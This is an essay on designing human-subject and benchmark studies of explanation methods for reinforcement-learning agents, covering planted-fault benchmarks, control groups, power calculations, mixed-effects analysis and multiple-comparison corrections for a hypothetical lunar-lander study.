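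Knowing which inputs matter may not help much in predicting decisions. For the models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised a score for naming the right inputs by 16.8 points, from 61.6 to 78.4, but raised the accuracy of predictions by only 4.7 points. To predict a decision, the investigator also needed the thresholds, which a list of important inputs doesn't contain. Similarly, a good saliency map of the lander may correctly show an engineer that falling speed and tilt matter, but not what speed is too fast.

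### Faults that nobody planted

A benchmark can contain only the faults that somebody thought of. Rachum and colleagues list several faults that their benchmark leaves out, including errors in the flow of data and software that changes between training and use. Their other paper, *BXRL*, mentions a fleet of robotaxis that learned to brake too hard near cyclists. Nobody inserted that fault, and there may be no single line of code to correct. Reports of real incidents would make more realistic test cases, but the incidents often depend on project-specific details that are hard to reproduce.

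Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief extra training changes only a small part of a model, so a planted habit may leave clearer traces than one that develops over the whole of training. Success also depended heavily on how the habit was planted. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest kind of model and 22.2% with the hardest. On the hardest kind, nine of the twelve tools gave worse results than using no tool. A benchmark that used only the easiest kind would have led people to choose tools that fail on the others.

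Scoring against an answer key can even count a correct discovery as a mistake. The models in AuditBench had some odd behaviors before anyone planted new ones. An investigator who found one of the original behaviors would have found a real problem but would get no credit for it.

Most tests also use one fault at a time. Suppose the lander has both a faulty altitude sensor and a discount factor that is too low. A coder who correctly repairs the sensor may still get a repair score of 0 if the agent continues to ignore a crash forty steps ahead, even though the coder found one of the two faults. Rachum and colleagues suggest adding new combinations of faults, mainly to prevent the coder from relying on memory.

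The hardest case is a fault that the user has no reason to suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) again studied classifiers that rely on irrelevant clues, but assumed that the user didn't know which clue to look for. The three types of explanation they tested were ineffective, especially when the clue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal such clues.

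Adebayo and colleagues also found that saliency methods sometimes pointed to an irrelevant clue in classifiers that didn't use it. EvalXRL would miss this kind of error because every coder receives a broken agent. Adding a few working agents would show how often each method leads a coder to "repair" one unnecessarily.

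## How should a study compare explanation methods?

Suppose a research team wants to find out if explanations help an engineer decide whether to let a trained lander fly at a gusty site. A small decision tree, a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips or a chart of reward bars might help, but watching ordinary recordings might help just as much.

### One user and one decision

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should define an explanation's goal and audience before they choose a measure. Here the user is an engineer who knows how landers fly but didn't train this one. The decision depends on how the lander behaves in many situations, so the explanation target is the whole policy. The team picks four explanations to compare: a tree with 8 leaves, a tree with 64 leaves, HIGHLIGHTS clips, and reward bars for a few states.

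The test question should resemble the decision, so it concerns the whole flight instead of the next thrust. Participants see a picture of the lander partway down, with its speed and the wind marked, and predict whether it will come to rest on the pad, come to rest beside it, crash, or drift out of view. To find the correct answer, the team simulates the rest of the flight from each pictured state. Because gusts are random, they do this 100 times and keep only the states from which at least 95 flights end the same way. Each ending is correct in a quarter of the questions, so someone who always answers "crash" scores 25%.

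At the end, participants also approve or reject the lander. This is the decision that matters in practice, but it produces only one answer per lander, so it works better as a secondary measure.

Two rules for the questions come from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested whether people could predict what classifiers would do. The study balanced the cases a classifier got right against those it got wrong, so that nobody could score well just by knowing the true answer. For the lander, about half the flights should end in a way that a good pilot wouldn't expect. The study also made people answer every question. If participants can skip the hard ones, a method that covers only a few situations looks better than it is.

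### More than one environment, more than one lander

A method that helps with the lander may not help elsewhere. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people to learn to predict image classifiers using six kinds of saliency map. A score of 1 meant the maps helped no more than seeing the same images without them. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, the Grad-CAM method scored 1.34 and a simple method called Saliency scored 1.06. For a classifier that sorted leaves, Saliency was joint best at 1.13, ahead of Grad-CAM. None of the maps helped with a classifier that often confused two kinds of fox.

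The same happened with agents. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues tested HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars in Pac-Man and on a simulated highway. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritised, although Towers and colleagues describe the task as judging which of two agents was better. Reward bars helped in both environments, but HIGHLIGHTS clips beat randomly chosen ones only in Pac-Man.

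The team therefore adds a simulated highway and an HIV treatment simulator, each with its own four-way question. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) shows how a treatment policy can fit into such a study. Its participants saw a summary of a policy and then predicted the policy's actions in states that the summary left out.

Each environment also needs several trained policies. Training involves chance, and two runs that differ only in their *random seed*, the number that starts the random choices, can produce landers with different habits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Its usual margin of error for an average over n runs is

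margin = t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between runs and t is a multiplier that shrinks towards 1.96 as n grows. Suppose the tree's benefit to participants varies from lander to lander with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four landers, the margin on its average benefit is about 16 points, even if thousands of people take part. With ten landers, it is about 7. The team trains ten landers, some with planted weaknesses such as a poor response to wind from the left.

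Before making any explanations, the team sets aside the test states and removes any that closely resemble the states the explanations will show. It adjusts each method's settings on two landers that participants never see and gives every method the same number of attempts.

### Four groups without a working explanation

All participants see the same few example flights. They then have six minutes with whatever their group receives.

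| Control group | What it receives | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The example flights again | People would have known the answers anyway |
| Plain video | Randomly chosen flights by the same lander | Watching the lander would have helped as much |
| Swapped explanation | A genuine explanation of a different lander | People tried harder because they had something to study |
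| Full information | A written account of the lander's real weaknesses | The questions were too hard for anyone |

Plain video is the hardest of these controls for a method to beat, because it takes no extra work to produce. A single random selection could be unusually good or bad, so Septon and colleagues made ten random summaries for the highway and five for Pac-Man. The lander team can also make several random summaries.

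A study should also include a swapped explanation, a less obvious control that tests whether gains come from extra effort rather than from the explanation's content. Colin and colleagues gave one group maps that marked eye-catching parts of each image and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group scored 0.95 for the huskies, 0.94 for the foxes and 1.02 for the leaves. These scores are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but they suggest that extra effort didn't produce the gains from the real maps.

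Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared real explanations with ones that were true but empty. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for others to start drawing US Social Security pensions. An empty explanation might be that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The real one was that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. In a later test without help, people who had read real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 2.87 for those who had read none and 3.05 for those who had read empty ones. People were equally satisfied with the adviser whether its explanations were real or empty.

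The gap between real and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the gap between real explanations and none was not (p = 0.07). People given real explanations did earn significantly larger bonuses than either other group. A team that used only the empty explanations as a control would have reported a clearer success than one that used only the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues consider false explanations unsuitable as a baseline. Their objection is reasonable, because a swapped explanation may mislead people, and a useless method could then beat it just by not misleading them. The lander team should use the swapped group to check for effort and require a method to beat plain video before calling it useful.

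Giving people full information serves the same purpose as the "cheat oracle" in the repair benchmark EvalXRL. If people who have read about the lander's weakness still get only 30% right, no explanation method was likely to score well.

### Six minutes for everyone

People often take longer with an explanation than without one. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested ways to stop people from misreading explanations. The baseline group took 10.1 minutes on average and the other two groups took about 16, so any advantage in those two groups could come partly from the extra time. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), people compared agents using video summaries that they could pause and replay as often as they liked, so viewing time may have differed between the methods there too.

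Fixing the time at six minutes solves this but may put trees at a disadvantage. Milani and colleagues note that some readable formats take more effort at first and suit users who will benefit from them over a long period. The team could bring everyone back for a second session with a new lander. If people with trees improve much more than people with clips, a single session underrates trees.

The amount of information is harder to equalise than time, because six minutes of video and a decision tree don't contain comparable facts. The team can at least change one thing at a time. Septon and colleagues changed two, showing videos to the groups without reward bars and still images to the groups with them, because people need time to read the bars. The bars helped even though those groups had no video, so the benefit is convincing, but its size is uncertain.

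The form of the question can also favour one method. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people read a summary of an agent or watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, then picked the matching agent from three short videos. People who had watched clips could compare videos, whereas readers had to imagine how a description would look on screen. The lander question uses a still picture, which doesn't closely resemble any of the four explanations.

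Participants also need to understand what they are looking at. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants had up to three attempts at a quiz on the game and basic ideas about causes, and all of them passed on the first. If a quiz on decision trees excluded a third of the people assigned to trees, while a quiz on clips excluded nobody, the remaining tree readers would be unusually able. A study should report how many people fail in each group and repeat the main comparison with those people included.

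### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

The team also has to stop explanations from giving away the answers. Hase and Bansal point out that the explainer LIME displays a predicted probability, so anyone who sees its output for a test case can tell what the classifier will do. They therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. Colin and colleagues also removed the explanations during the test, but let people look back at the training examples so that the test wouldn't depend on memory.

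For the lander, the main risk is that reward bars reveal the answer. A tall negative bar labelled "crash" would almost tell people how the flight ends, so they see bars only for the training states. The trees can stay on the screen because even a correctly traced path shows only the next thrust.

The team can check for leaks by showing a few people the explanations without the pictures. If they guess the endings more than 25% of the time, the explanations reveal something about the endings. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) includes this check in a score for explanations in words. A language model tries to predict each answer from the explanation alone, and the question counts as leaking if the model gets it right. The score is the average of two numbers, the gain on leaking questions and the gain on non-leaking ones. In two collections of explanations written by people, about 85%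 and 97% leaked.

Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 30 points on 80 leaking questions and by 4 points on 20 others. The plain average gain is 24.8 points, and the adjusted average, which weights the two groups equally, is 17. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) objects that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem. The example supports this objection, because 15 of the 17 points still come from questions that people could answer without understanding anything. Reporting the 4 points separately would be more informative.

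### How many people?

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise from 25%, the score for guessing, to 35%, which is about what people achieved with reward forecasts in the Ms. Pac-Man study. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% *power*, meaning that if the 10-point gap is real, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of independent answers per group is

n = (1.96·√(2·p̄·(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

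where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average, here 0.30. The top of the fraction is (1.27 + 0.54)², or about 3.3, and the bottom is 0.01. That makes about 330 answers in each group. Halving the gap to 5 points would raise the number to about 1,250.

If each person answers four questions, the answers aren't independent, because somebody who gets one right is more likely to get the next one right. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that ignoring such grouping makes margins of error too narrow and p-values too small. The usual correction is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

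design effect = 1 + ρ·(m − 1)

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. In practice, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. With four answers and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, so the team needs 330 × 1.3 = 429 answers, or about 108 people per group. Eight questions each would reduce this to 71 people. But extra questions help less and less, and no number of them could bring the group below 33 people.

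The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect it aims to detect. *Explanation Navigator* assumed a medium-sized effect and needed about 53 people in each of six groups. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) divided 38 people among three groups. Its main comparison had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.86 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit.

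The formula also assumes that answers are grouped only by person, but answers about the same lander or the same state are probably correlated too. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) recommends simulation for such designs. The team would simulate thousands of data sets with a true 10-point gap and plausible differences between people, states and landers, then analyse each one as planned. The share with a significant result is the estimated power.

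### One method per person, or all of them?

Each participant sees one method in a *between-person* study and several in a *within-person* study, where differences in ability largely cancel out. If the correlation of 0.1 also holds between a person's answers under different methods, a within-person comparison of two methods needs about 75 people in total (330 × 0.9 / 4), compared with 216 for a between-person comparison.

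The drawback is that people learn during the study. Hase and Bansal tested people before and after they saw explanations of the same examples. Colin and colleagues object to designs in which people always see the unexplained version first, because practice may cause the improvement. *CausalXRL* gave each person different questions under its two conditions, and *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) randomly varied which of two summaries people saw first. Varying the order balances general practice, but it can't undo what people have learned. For example, someone who has read a full account of a lander's weakness will remember it when they see the tree.

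Separate groups also make a study easier to extend. Colin and colleagues point out that later researchers can test a new method on new people and compare the results with the old ones, at a cost of about $50 per method and task in their study. Repeating the no-explanation group each time would be wise, since the people who sign up may change.

The lander team has four methods and four controls, so at 108 people per group, a between-person study of a single environment needs 864 people. Nobody will find that many flight-control engineers. A reasonable compromise is to run the large study with people who have some technical training, then compare the best method with plain video in a within-person study of 75 engineers. Each engineer would see a different lander under each condition, with the order of conditions and the pairing of landers with conditions chosen at random. If the two groups'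 results differ, the engineers' results should count for more, because the engineers will make the decision.

### Does a cheap measure predict the human result?

The team also records each method's fidelity and size. If one of these ranked the methods in the same order as people's scores did, later studies could use it for a first selection. The usual check is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

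where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Suppose a proxy and a human test each rank eight methods, and the ranks differ by 3, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 places. The squares add up to 28, so r = 1 − 168/504, or 0.67. This looks like good agreement, but it isn't significant. The table combines cutoffs from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* and a similar list from the University of Washington.

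| Methods compared | Correlation needed at the 5% level (two-sided) |
|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |

Four methods can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly or be exact opposites about 8% of the time. The lander study therefore can't validate a proxy by itself. Adding trees with 16, 32 and 128 leaves would provide more methods to rank, but a strong correlation might then show only that the proxy can rank trees.

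Colin and colleagues compared scores on a standard faithfulness test with usefulness to people, using six methods in each of three tasks. Methods that scored well were no more useful than the others, and possibly less. This is a good reason not to assume that faithfulness predicts usefulness. But with only six methods per task, they could have missed even a fairly strong relation.

### The analysis

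The main analysis has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effects of able people, easy states and predictable landers. A *mixed-effects model* does this by estimating all of them together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(method) + u(person) + v(state) + w(policy)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, a sets the level for the plain-video group, and b is the method's effect. The other terms raise or lower the chance for a particular person, state or policy. If a corresponds to 25%, b = 0.48 raises the chance to 35%. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) explains that treating both participants and test items as random samples lets the result generalise beyond the items tested. The same reasoning applies to the lander's policies.

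The method's effect may vary between landers, for instance if trees help with some and not others. The model can include this variation too. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand accents, explains that including such terms tends to reduce false positives but can make real effects harder to detect. The team has good reason to include them, because the engineer will have to judge a lander that wasn't in the team's study.

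Returns and fidelity scores also need margins across training runs. The *bootstrap* is one way to calculate them. A program randomly draws ten landers from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that such intervals were too narrow with three runs per task but good with about ten. But it pooled runs from many tasks, so ten runs in each of three environments may not be enough. *Position* (2024) found that it took more than 100 seeds per environment to reliably separate all the training algorithms it compared. Ten landers may therefore be enough to estimate a large gap in return between two trees, but not a small one.

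Response times are also noisy. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people with 40 items each. The lander study has about a quarter of that, so small differences in speed call for caution.

Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. Four methods, three controls other than full information, and three environments make 36 tests. If none of the methods worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The team could name four main tests, one for each method against plain video in the lander environment, and require p < 0.0125 for each. This would raise the required sample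 from 108 to about 152 people per group.

The Bonferroni correction would be very strict for the other 32 tests. Rachum and colleagues plan to use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported discoveries. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. With p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2, Bonferroni accepts only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first two.

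Corrections work only if the team can't choose its tests after seeing the results, so it should publish its plan beforehand. *The As-If Machine* (2026) is a useful model, although it studied attitudes to science funding and satellites. It registered its hypotheses, its target of 300 people per group and the effect size used to set that target, and it later listed the analyses it had added. The lander team should also register its rules for excluding people, because changing them after seeing the scores could greatly alter the sample. Septon and colleagues removed participants who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, which left 127 of 164 in the highway experiment and 159 of 164 in the Pac-Man one.

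### Five results and no total

The figures in this table are invented. They assume 152 people per group and a network that earns a return of 240. The team measures agreement while the tree flies the lander.

| Group | Fidelity (agreement) | Compactness | Human accuracy | Time per answer | Return if it replaces the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 70% | 8 leaves | 46% | 20 s | 150 |
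| Large tree | 92% | 64 leaves | 38% | 45 s | 230 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | – | 6 clips | 50% | 15 s | – |
| Reward bars | – | 30 bars | 41% | 25 s | – |
| No explanation | – | – | 27% | 12 s | – |
| Plain video | – | – | 40% | 15 s | – |
| Swapped explanation | – | – | 25% | 24 s | – |
| Full information | – | – | 78% | 18 s | – |

Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points, before allowing for differences between landers. All four methods look successful when compared with no explanation, but only the clips are clearly better than plain video (p = 0.002). The small tree is 6 points ahead of video, too little to pass the corrected threshold, and the large tree is slightly behind video. The large tree would still be the better replacement for the network, because its return is almost the same as the network's.

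If the team combines the columns into one score, the ranking depends on the weights and the scale. With equal weights on fidelity and human accuracy, the large tree wins by 65 to 58. With 20% on fidelity and 80% on human accuracy, the small tree wins by 50.8 to 48.8. The order changes at a fidelity weight of about 27%, and the data don't show whether the right weight is above or below that. If it first rescales each measure so that the better tree gets 100 and the worse gets 0, equal weights produce a tie.

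The clips have no agreement score. Counting the missing score as zero would give the clips 25 points under equal weights, far below both trees, even though people predicted the lander best with the clips.

Separate columns are also safer because a method that scores well on one kind of fidelity may not score well on another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, found that training models to improve on one measure of faithfulness didn't consistently improve them on others. It couldn't determine which measure was closest to the truth because there was no independent answer to check them against. Separate columns also let readers start with the measure they need, such as accuracy for an engineer who has to approve the lander, or return for one who wants to replace the network with a tree.
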